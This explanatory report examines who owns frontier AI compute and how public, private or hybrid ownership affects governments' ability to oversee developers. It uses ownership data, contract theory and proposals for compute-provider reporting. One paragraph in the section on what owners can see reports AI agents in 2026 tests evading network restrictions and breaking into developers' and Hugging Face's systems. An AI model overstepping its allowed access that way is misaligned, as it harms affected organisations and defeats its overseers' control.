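# Public versus private ownership of frontier compute and its effects on oversight

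## Who owns frontier compute and what oversight requires

Frontier compute consists of clusters of specialised chips large enough to train the most capable AI models of the day, or to serve them to a wide public. Companies own most of it. Governments now own a small part, though as recently as 2019 they owned most of the world's largest AI machines. Most frontier developers, the companies or public bodies that train the most capable models, do not own the chips they use. Proposals to change who owns frontier compute range from public research clusters to government shareholdings in AI companies and state-run AI projects. They all raise the question of how ownership affects oversight, which is the ability of a body other than the developer to set rules, see what the developer does, check it and impose consequences.

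### What a cluster consists of

A cluster needs land with a power supply and a building with cooling and electrical equipment. The building holds racks of chips, wired together so that thousands can work on one job. Software divides up the work, restarts what fails and keeps each customer's data separate. In March 2025 the most powerful known cluster was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 200,000 chips, $7 billion of hardware and 300 megawatts of power, about as much as 250,000 American households use.

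These layers have different lifetimes, which is one reason different parties pay for them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) examines the share prospectus that the developer Anthropic published in October 2026. Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for five years, while some of its power and building contracts run for 20. Because the chips will be out of date within a decade, an investor who wants 20 years of steady rent has little reason to own them.

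OpenAI's planned campus in southern Ohio shows how many parties can be involved. OpenAI will lease it from SB Energy, a company of the Japanese investment group SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The campus's planned ten gigawatts is more than thirty times the power of Colossus in early 2025. The lease runs for 20 years (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*), and the chip designer Nvidia backs the financing of the first five gigawatts, supplies all the chips and invests $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

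Anthropic's arrangements are even more scattered. Under a scheme called Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Fluidstack is one of the companies that develop and operate sites for the scheme. The Australian financial group Macquarie and GIC, which invests Singapore's state reserves, will own and fund a group of new American data centres, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*. Some of the chips belong to a financing vehicle separate from all these companies. It bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of which Broadcom guarantees, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

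It helps to distinguish three roles. The owner holds title to the land, the building or the chips. The operator keeps the machines running and controls physical and software access to them. The developer trains and serves models on those machines. Google fills all three roles for its Gemini models, while Anthropic is mostly just a developer.

### Five companies hold most of the chips

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI computing power it tracks, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These five American companies, known as hyperscalers, own computing on the largest scale, and all except Meta run large businesses renting it out. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), mostly as TPUs, the chips it designs itself. All Chinese companies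 together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

These shares are measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power as a given stock of AI chips. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure uses peak specifications, and real performance varies with the job. Google held about five million H100-equivalents.

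Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from sellers' revenue. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch uses average prices to convert the revenue of Nvidia and other vendors into numbers of chips. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, usually about half. Epoch divides that share among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. It attributes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to those two companies. Epoch then uses a Monte Carlo model, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, to produce a median and an interval.

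Other Epoch pages give lower figures. One puts the five hyperscalers' share at around 60%, but it covers only Nvidia computing power, and adding Google's and Amazon's own chips raises their share of the whole. An Epoch AI newsletter post put their share of all AI compute at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. That figure is probably lower because of a double count that Epoch later fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, a correction on 15 April removed about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips that had also been counted under "Other", inflating the world total by around 5%. Reducing the total from 21 million to 20 million raises the hyperscalers' 14 million from two-thirds to 70%.

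Corrections on this scale are normal for such data. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its chip sales *Changelog* (2026). Epoch also attributes ownership loosely. It counts all of Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it. It is safe to say that the hyperscalers hold a large majority, but the 71% figure is not reliable to the nearest percentage point.

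A bigger problem is that the ownership count stops at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled that year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast similar growth for 2026. If that forecast was right, about two-thirds of the computing power that existed in December 2026 was made after the count ended. It is hard to say which way the ownership shares have moved since. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the hyperscalers, and Broadcom planned to sell TPUs to outsiders such as Anthropic, so some of those chips would no longer count as Google's. But the hyperscalers were still raising their capital spending by about 70% a year.

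### The shift from public to private machines

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that came into service between 2019 and early 2025. Each system had to be on one campus, contain chips suited to training AI, and have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it started operating. They classified a system as private if a company owned it, public if a government body or university owned it, and "public/private" if it had owners from both sectors or was a private project that got more than 25% of its funding from a government.

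The public share of total performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%. Governments kept building, but the performance of the leading government and university machines grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about eight. In 2019 the largest systems included Summit and Sierra, two US Department of Energy machines that served many branches of science. By March 2025 the largest known public system, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

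Pilz and colleagues estimate that their sample covers only 10% to 20% of the capacity that fits their definition, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Adding one more giant cluster could noticeably change the public and private shares. Governments publish far more about their machines than companies do, so the sample probably contains too much public compute, and the true shift to private owners may have been larger. The coding could cause the opposite error because, read literally, it counts a state-owned company as private. That would matter most for China, but Chinese machines made up only about 15% of the total in March 2025, so reclassifying them all as public would still leave companies elsewhere with most of the world's capacity.

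### What OpenAI and Anthropic own

Epoch AI's newest release on the subject, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026), groups AI chips by user instead of by owner. It gives these estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025. The last column draws on Epoch's notes about where each developer gets its chips.

| Developer | Compute in use, H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main owners of the chips |
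|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceX, partly with outside investors |

The medians for the five developers add up to about six million H100-equivalents, out of some 20 million that vendors had sold by then. Even after allowing for chips still waiting to be installed, Epoch puts the developers' combined share below half. Hyperscalers use much of their compute for other work, such as choosing advertisements or serving ordinary cloud customers, so a hyperscaler's share of the world's AI chips is a poor guide to its share of frontier development.

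OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used, and the deals of 2026 have mostly added rented capacity. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure expenses. Global Data Center Hub found in Anthropic's prospectus that by 30 June the company had also signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had yet to begin. The prospectus describes Anthropic as renting its compute, even though Anthropic (2025) had earlier announced a "$50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure" at sites in Texas and New York. Anthropic does, however, expect capital spending and long leases to make up a growing part of its costs. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described OpenAI as turning from building compute to renting it.

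xAI was the exception among independent developers, since it owned most of what it used. SpaceX then acquired it and began renting out capacity, including the whole of Colossus 1, to Anthropic. The contract is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Relations with the older suppliers are no simpler: Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, hold shares in it and buy its models, as Forlini noted.

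### Ownership and its neighbours

Ownership is a set of rights to use a thing, rent it out, sell it, and decide how it is used where contracts and the law don't specify. Economists call the last of these residual control rights. Under public ownership, a state body or public university holds these rights, and under private ownership, companies or investors do. Under hybrid ownership, the state and companies each hold some of the rights over a cluster or over the firm that runs it. This definition is narrower than the mixed category in the supercomputer data, which includes any system with a large enough government grant, even if the government gets no rights in return. It also matters which state is the owner, because a Singaporean fund's stake in data centres in the United States gives the American government no ownership rights.

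Regulation is separate from ownership. The United States uses export controls to decide which Nvidia chips may go to China, although it does not own the chips. These controls are not fully enforced, and Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. A government can also own a machine without having written any rules for the models that run on it.

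Access means permission to run work on a cluster. A ministry or a university can rent private chips through a cloud service. A national AI research resource, such as NAIRR in the United States, is a publicly funded programme that gives researchers computing, data and models, and it can allocate time on machines that belong to someone else. The landlord of a data centre, by contrast, may have no right to run anything on the chips inside.

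A data centre's location also determines which country's courts and inspectors can reach it. American hyperscalers build in many countries, and Chinese companies reportedly rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which US export rules still allowed in early 2026. The phrase "sovereign AI" blurs the difference between location and ownership. Nvidia uses it for projects that build up a country's own AI capacity. National governments promote these projects, but companies generally own them. They brought in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

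### The four tasks of oversight

A rule that developers must test every new model before release for its ability to break into computer systems involves four oversight tasks. Someone must have the authority to write the rule and change it. Someone must know that a new model exists and is near release, which may require knowing who is using a cluster and for what. Someone must run or repeat the tests rather than trust the developer's results. Someone must also be able to impose consequences on a developer that skips the tests, such as a fine, a ban on release or the loss of its compute. One agency may do all of this, or a legislature, a regulator, an outside tester and a court may divide the work. A body that does one task well may be unable to do another. For example, an inspector may know exactly what a developer is doing but have no power to stop it.

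Capture means that a public body comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees, buys from or part-owns. This can happen without bribery, because an agency that depends on a company for expertise, revenue or a working service has reasons to go easy on it.

Lock-in means that a choice of owner, supplier or contract has become too costly to reverse. The contract may be expensive to leave, as with a 20-year lease, or software and staff skills may fit only one supplier's machines.

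State leverage is a government's ability to change a developer's conduct through threats and offers that the developer believes. A government's threat to drop a supplier is more believable if the government has fallback capacity, meaning computing and models it could use if either cut off the other.

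## Who decides what contracts and rules leave open

A contract for a cluster can fix the number of chips, the price and the hours of service, but it can't list every threat, fault and new capability that will turn up while the cluster runs, or what the operator should do about each. Economists call such a contract incomplete, and whoever holds the residual control rights decides what the contract leaves open. *Going Headless?* (2026) describes a current example, in which companies sell specialised AI tools through someone else's platform. Their contract may cover how a tool works with the platform today, but not what happens if the platform's owner changes how it ranks tools or launches a rival one. The owner decides those matters because it controls the platform.

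If contracts could cover everything, it wouldn't matter who owned what, because a government could get any result it wanted from a private company by writing it into the contract (Hart 2003, *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*). Ownership gives a government extra power only because contracts have gaps. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) developed the standard theory of when a government should want that power, with prisons in mind.

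### A manager with two uses for effort

In the model, a government wants a service from a facility, such as a prison, that one manager runs. Under private ownership, the manager owns the facility and works under contract. Under public ownership, the government owns it and employs the manager. Either way, they agree on a basic service and a price before the manager starts work.

The manager then puts effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. The first saves c(e) but lowers quality, a loss to society of b(e). The second is worth β(i) to society after any extra running costs. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it to a court, so they can't make it part of the contract. Neither kind of change breaches the contract. A prison can hire cheaper guards, for instance, and still deliver the basic service.

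Once the manager has found ways to cut costs or improve quality, the two sides renegotiate and split any gain equally. The amount to split depends on what each side could do without the other's consent, which depends on ownership. A private owner can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving. A quality improvement earns the owner nothing unless the government agrees to pay for it, so the owner has to bargain and gets half its value.

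A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change. The government could also replace the manager and still use part of the idea, losing a share λ of its value. λ ranges from 0, if anyone could replace the manager, to 1, if the idea is useless without the manager. The manager can bargain only over that share and gets half of it.

In the table, c′ is the saving from one more unit of cost-cutting effort, b′ is the quality that unit destroys, and β′ is the value of one more unit of effort on quality. The easiest gains come first, so c′ and β′ fall as effort rises. The manager adds effort until the reward for another unit falls to its cost of 1.

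| Arrangement | Cost cutting stops when | Quality improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private ownership | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public ownership | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

The private owner cuts costs too much because the owner ignores the damage to quality (b′), and improves quality too little because half the value goes to the government. The public manager takes the damage into account, since the government considers the effect on quality before approving a cut. But the manager receives at most half of any gain, and less if the government can get part of it without the manager (λ below 1), and so does too little cost cutting and too little quality improvement.

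Hart and colleagues conclude that costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality may be higher or lower. They find that private ownership is clearly better when cost cutting does little harm. Public ownership is clearly better when the harm nearly cancels the savings and either quality improvements are unimportant or public managers are hard to replace.

### An example with numbers

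Suppose c = 4√e, b = ke, β = 4√i and λ = 0.8. These functions are invented, and k is the quality lost per unit of effort spent cutting costs. The surplus is the cost saving plus the net change in quality, minus the manager's effort.

| k | Arrangement | Effort e | Effort i | Cost saving | Net change in quality | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Best for society | 2.8 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
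| 0.2 | Private | 4.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | Public | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 | Best for society | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | Private | 4.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | Public | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

When k is 0.2, quality is about the same under both kinds of ownership, and private ownership is better because it saves far more money. When k rises to 1, the private owner behaves exactly as before because the owner's reward hasn't changed. But the damage from cost cutting now cancels the whole gain in quality, so public ownership is better. The two are equally good when k is about 0.64.

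That crossing point depends heavily on λ. It drops to about 0.41 when the public manager is irreplaceable (λ = 1). If λ is 0.4, private ownership remains better all the way to k = 1.

Hart and colleagues assume that cost cuts never destroy more than they save, and in this example k = 1 is the highest value that meets the assumption at the private owner's level of effort. They call the assumption important, and for AI it's doubtful. Skipping a cheap security check could let someone steal a model that took billions of dollars to build. At k = 2 the public surplus is still 3.7, but the private surplus is −1, so society would have been better off if the private manager had done nothing beyond the basic service.

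### Evidence from prisons and ambulances

Hart and colleagues estimated that private prisons in the United States cost perhaps 10% less than public ones, mainly because public guards earned about 15% more. They had little evidence on quality. Over fifteen months, one private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. Tennessee's government nevertheless rated all three highly and played down the difference because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

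A much better test came from Stockholm County, Sweden, where patients got a public or a private ambulance almost at random, so differences between patients can't explain the results. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, found that private ambulances cost less and did better on measures in the contracts, such as response time, but did worse on what the contracts left out. A patient's risk of dying within three years was 1.4% higher with a private ambulance, which adds up to 420 more deaths a year. They also present evidence that the private firms saved money by using lower-quality staff.

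This result matches what the model predicts for a service in which cost cutting does serious damage. But it comes from one county, which may have written poor contracts. *Procure Better*, a research project at the Swedish economics institute IFN, uses a later change in Stockholm's requirements to test whether buyers with more expertise can solve the problem.

### What cost cutting means at a cluster

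At a cluster, cutting costs can mean hiring fewer security engineers, monitoring customers' use less closely, or testing a model for two weeks instead of six. Improving quality can mean finding better ways to contain a dangerous model or detect misuse. A contract can specify chip-hours, uptime and a particular test, but it's much harder to specify how thoroughly testers should look for dangerous behaviour nobody has seen before.

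Prison contracts have the same weakness. Many rely on the standards of the American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons. Hart and colleagues counted 463 of these standards for adult institutions. Most require a prison to have a written policy on some matter, but don't say what the policy should be. A law that only requires developers to publish a safety policy has the same gap.

Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and because invention matters a great deal. Supplying computing power is similar, since the buyer can measure it and the hardware improves quickly. Deciding which models to train, how far to test them and when to release them is more like the use of force in a prison, which they found very hard to define in a contract. So the case for public control of a cluster is stronger for those decisions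 than for the chips.

Their discussion of armed forces bears most directly on oversight. A general in a public army can rebel, but the government can dismiss the general on suspicion. If a private company owned the army, the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might come too late. A government that owned and controlled a cluster could likewise stop a worrying training run without first showing that anyone had broken a rule.

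This assumes that the government recognises a harmful cost cut when a manager proposes one. If its officials can't tell that a shorter test is dangerous, they will approve it, and the only protection left is that public managers gain little from cutting costs.

It's hard to say how high λ would be at a public cluster. If few people can run a cluster of 100,000 chips, the government can't easily replace them, which raises λ and strengthens the case for public ownership. But those people could probably earn more at a private company, and the model leaves out the difficulty of hiring them.

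### People outside the contract

In the model, the government buys the service and represents everyone the service affects. Most private clusters instead serve companies and consumers. If criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, neither the hospital nor its patients have a contract with the developer or the cluster's owner.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines a similar problem, in which companies use data to draw conclusions about people. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties could strike a deal, and it wouldn't matter who held the rights at the start. But no company can negotiate with millions of people, so the outcome depends on who holds the rights at the start, as it does with harm from AI.

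This weakens the case for private ownership. In the standard model, a private owner gets half the value of a quality improvement because the government pays for it. If an improvement protects only outsiders and nobody pays for it, the owner gets nothing and doesn't make it. In the example above, effort i then falls to zero and the private surplus falls by 3 at every value of k. Public ownership then yields a larger surplus, 5.1 to 4, even when cost cutting does no harm.

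That is an extreme case. Customers pay for improvements they notice, such as a more capable model, and some safety improvements also help customers. Liability would narrow the gap too, because an owner who had to compensate victims would take account of some of the damage. A public owner may not care about all outsiders equally, since a national government has less reason to worry about harm abroad.

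Competition also helps only in some cases. If customers can judge quality and have many suppliers, private owners make the right choices, because every loss of quality lowers the price they can charge. Hart and colleagues thought this described schools fairly well but not hospitals, where patients often can't tell that a hospital has saved money on their care. AI customers can compare speed, price and usefulness, but they can't easily see how well a company guards its models, and they have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Competition may even make these problems worse if it rewards the company that releases first.

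Privatisation doesn't by itself bring competition. Hart and colleagues note that several public bodies could compete to provide a service and that a private company could be a monopoly.

### Governments with other motives

Hart and colleagues first assume that the government wants what is best for society, then consider a politician who takes bribes. The buyer of a private facility expects a share of future profits and will pay a large bribe to get it. A future public manager will pay nothing, because the government could replace them before they had gained anything from the job. A corrupt politician therefore privatises too much, while a politician who wants to reward supporters with public jobs keeps too much in public hands.

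The effect of patronage is less predictable than this suggests. *Opportunistic privatization* (2023), a study of formerly socially owned enterprises in Serbia from 2001 to 2019, argues that politicians can also buy votes by privatising. Before an election they offer subsidies to a company's new managers, who in return run it to the politicians' advantage. A subsidised private cluster could serve the same purpose, for example if its owner kept a site open in a marginal constituency.

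### Rules and leases can move control without a sale

Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another incomplete contract, which specifies what a company must do in some situations and leaves the rest to the owner. Unlike a contract, though, a law doesn't need the company's consent. In their model the government must pay for any improvement the contract left out, but a legislature can require the company to make the improvement at its own expense. It can also give a regulator the power to halt a training run on suspicion, which transfers one of the owner's most important residual rights without transferring ownership of the cluster.

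New rules take time to pass, however, and they have gaps of their own. Until the legislature acts, the company decides whatever the rules leave open. Regulation is therefore a better substitute for ownership when problems develop slowly or when the law gives the regulator broad emergency powers.

Leases can also separate control from ownership. In a footnote, Hart and colleagues say that the right to use a facility may matter more than owning it. If a government owns a prison but sells a company the right to run it for some years, the company holds the residual control rights for those years. A government that built a cluster and leased it to a developer on similar terms would own the chips but have little say over how the developer used them.

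Who decides also depends on the separate roles of owner, operator and developer. The operator decides how much to spend on physical security and network monitoring, while the developer decides how much to spend on testing its models. A government that bought the building and the chips but acquired no rights over the models would, at most, change who decides the spending on security and monitoring.

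A tenant does not always have full control either. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the theory to AI agents that act through a person's account on an online platform. The person holds the account, but the platform controls how the agent may operate, which can determine how much the account is worth to them. A developer that rents chips is in a similar position if its landlord can change the software or cancel at short notice. SpaceX can cancel Anthropic's contract for Colossus 1 at short notice, which gives it some power over Anthropic whatever the other terms are.

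### Dividing the work with private companies

Hart later extended the model to public-private partnerships. In this version, all the providers are private. The government can contract with one company to build a prison and another to run it, or with a single company to do both. Hart calls the second arrangement a partnership.

A company building a prison can make two kinds of effort. Both make the building cheaper to run, but useful effort also improves its quality, while harmful effort lowers it. Hart's example of harmful effort is an electric fence that lets the operator hire fewer guards but isn't what the government had in mind. A company that only builds the prison gains nothing from lower running costs, so it makes neither kind of effort and puts up the cheapest building the contract allows. A company that will also run the prison makes more of both.

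Separate contracts therefore work better when the government can describe the building precisely but not the service, and a partnership works better when the reverse is true. A data centre is fairly easy to describe in terms of power, cooling and chips. If the service is a set number of chip-hours for researchers, it is also easy to describe, and a partnership carries little risk. Preventing misuse and testing dangerous models are harder to describe, so if the service includes either, it's safer to hire the builder and the operator separately.

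Hart is unconvinced by the usual argument for partnerships, that private companies can raise money more cheaply, because few borrowers are safer than a government that can raise taxes. An important limitation for clusters is that the model ends when the first contract does, so it can't determine who should own the site afterwards or how long the contract should last.

It also assumes that both sides know the operator's costs. *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered* (Schmitz, 2023) drops a similar assumption from the 1997 model. When one side has information that the other lacks, the two may fail to agree on a change that would benefit both. Schmitz shows that ownership then matters even if the government can write contracts that reward good performance, which the 1997 model ruled out.

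Schmitz (2025), in *Public-Private Partnerships, Asymmetric Information, and Incomplete Contracts*, applies this idea to changes that become necessary after a contract has begun. Suppose one such change, a security upgrade at a private cluster, is worth 1 to the government. The contractor's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the contractor knows it. The government's best offer is 0.5, and the contractor refuses whenever the cost is higher, so half of all worthwhile upgrades don't happen. The expected combined gain is 0.375, compared with 0.5 if the government also knew the cost.

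In Schmitz's version of a partnership, the government works closely with the contractor and can pay to find out the true cost. This is worthwhile if finding out costs less than 0.125. Between 0.125 and 0.25, the government will still investigate because it can then pay the contractor less, but the investigation costs more than the benefit it produces. The contractor expects to be paid less later, so it asks for a higher price at the start. The government would have done better to be less involved in this case, so closer involvement doesn't always help it get a good price. Schmitz's model doesn't include hidden cuts in quality, which would give a government worried about them another reason to look closely.

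Schmidt (1995) adds that ownership affects who has inside information about a company. A government that privatises a company can therefore promise more credibly to let the manager profit from savings and not to rescue the company if it loses money.

Two further changes to the model are relevant to companies that would run public clusters alongside their own business. Dalen and Moen, in *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible*, let the government share the provider's costs. A private manager may then run up extra costs for private benefit, or use the public contract to subsidise other work. Schmitz, in *Partial Privatization and Incomplete Contracts*, allows shared ownership and shows that it can be the best arrangement because it reduces the drawbacks of full public ownership.

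### McGaughey's case against the theory

McGaughey (2025), in the World Inequality Lab working paper *Is public ownership or privatisation better?*, rejects the theory as illogical and unsupported by evidence. McGaughey argues that private contractors also have employees, who have no more reason to innovate than public ones. Hart and colleagues did consider companies whose owners don't manage them. They still expected such companies to cut costs too much, because owners and managers can share the savings, but they accepted that the effect on innovation could be positive or negative. Most clusters belong to such companies, so the model gives more reason to expect excessive cost cutting there than to expect innovation.

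McGaughey also says a government can give its employees the same authority, incentives and job security as a contractor. That's true of authority, but a public manager who can change how a cluster runs without asking anyone has in effect received the residual control rights. The example supports the theory's central idea that control matters more than formal ownership.

Another objection is that the asset managers who vote a company's shares don't receive the profits, which belong to the savers whose money they invest. This weakens the idea of an owner who gains from every cost cut, but executives still have an incentive to cut costs if their pay depends on profit.

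McGaughey argues that elected governments have more reason to improve a service than private monopolies do. This is a weaker objection to Hart and colleagues' model, which already assumes a government that wants what is best for society. In that model, the government's managers have weak incentives.

The 1997 paper makes a case for public prisons and a very strong one for public armed forces, so McGaughey's account of the theory as an argument for privatising almost everything isn't fair to that paper. The account fits Shleifer's *State Versus Private Ownership* better. Shleifer prefers private ownership wherever the incentives to innovate and control costs must be strong, and argues that contracts and regulation can deal with many social goals. The Stockholm study supports the model's prediction, including the part that counts against private providers.

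McGaughey argues that private ownership works when newcomers can get the land, money, materials and skills they need to compete. Where they can't, because of a natural monopoly, a network or scarce skills, public ownership gives better results at lower cost. The evidence compares countries' water, rail, electricity and internet services. Britain's mostly private water companies, for instance, charge more than those in nearly all the other countries compared, and the quality of bathing water is worse. But the comparisons cover single points in time and don't control for other differences between countries. McGaughey attributes high rail fares in Ireland and Norway to sparse populations, for example, and calls for data that follow ownership over time. The outcomes compared are prices and service quality, so they provide little evidence on whether a public owner is easier to oversee.

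Frontier compute is a plausible candidate for public ownership under McGaughey's test, because a few companies own most of it and a leading cluster is very expensive. These barriers to entry can be overcome, though, since xAI built its Colossus cluster without being a hyperscaler.

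## What owners and regulators can see and stop

A government that owned a cluster could halt a training run on suspicion, but someone would first have to notice something suspicious. Owning the machines is of limited help with that, because officials can learn little from the chips about what a model can do or what it is for.

### What a landlord knows

A company that owns and operates a cluster knows who pays for the chips, how many each customer uses and for how long. It can also record the network's layout, the power the chips draw and the volume of data passing between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says providers already collect all this to bill customers and catch fraud.

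These records are enough to estimate roughly how much computation went into a model. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a training run might achieve 40% of that speed. The total is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

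A customer serving a finished model to the public could run up the same bill. To tell training from serving, a provider can use software that recognises patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Such software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across providers. If three companies each supplied a third of the chips in the example, each would estimate about 0.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and none would see a run above the EU threshold.

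Electricity use is a cruder signal of AI training. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. Colossus drew up to 2,000 times as much in early 2025, so the largest sites are hard to hide. But a climate simulation can use power in much the same way as AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often detection by power use would raise false alarms.

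The owner can't check what data a developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test without the developer's help, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Either check would require access to the developer's code and data. The owner also can't infer a model's abilities or purpose from usage records, which could look the same for a model meant to repair software and one meant to break into it. Confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator, might eventually let developers prove such facts without revealing their code or data, but it needs more research.

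AI developers can see much more than the landlords who rent them compute, but even they can miss problems. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. A landlord would have had even less information. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic eventually found four cases in which its own models had gained access to real organisations' systems, but only because it had about 141,000 transcripts of its tests to search.

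### Compute providers as intermediaries

Regulators depend heavily on AI developers' own reports. Heim and colleagues proposed that they also use information from "compute providers", the companies that supply computing for AI. Providers would have four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would log who uses how much computing. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether a developer's computing jobs match what it has reported. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. Governments already use other companies this way. Banks must look out for money laundering, and airlines must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board.

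The United States briefly adopted part of the scheme. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports from developers whose training runs passed a threshold. It also covered providers whose clusters had very fast networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the 8-bit peak of 50,000 H100s. Providers were to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these checks to domestic customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

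The EU's law mainly puts duties on model developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. Ansari found in April 2026 that all three jurisdictions relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them. Large providers already handle security and record keeping as normal business practice, but verification and enforcement on a government's behalf remain mostly proposals.

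### Does the state need to own the cluster?

A government could get most of a landlord's powers by law.

| What an owner knows or can do | How a state could get it without ownership | What ownership would add |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the tenant | A duty on providers to check customers | Little |
| Count chips and hours | Usage reports, backed by audits | Figures that don't depend on a private owner's honesty |
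| Measure power use | The electricity supplier's meter | Little |
| Enter the building | A legal right of entry or a resident inspector | Entry without a dispute over the inspector's powers |
| Suspend service | A licence that a regulator can withdraw, or a power to order suspension | Speed and wider discretion, if the tenant's contract allows it |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government could oversee privately owned compute. Developers would notify the government before a large training run and might later need its approval. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run, though the auditor would learn nothing about the work itself. Inspectors could then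 visit and compare the chips with the reports. Belfield would also let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted these checks, which would give the regulator a serious penalty. The American government has already used export controls against a domestic developer.

A reporting law could also cover every large cluster in the country, whereas governments own few of the largest. A state that leased its cluster to a developer would know no more than any other owner that leased one out.

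Governments could also regulate compute providers the way they regulate railways or electricity networks. Such regulation usually requires providers to serve customers on reasonable terms and bans them from discriminating between customers. It may also separate business lines, so that the owner of the infrastructure can't compete with the companies that depend on it. In 1906, for instance, Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

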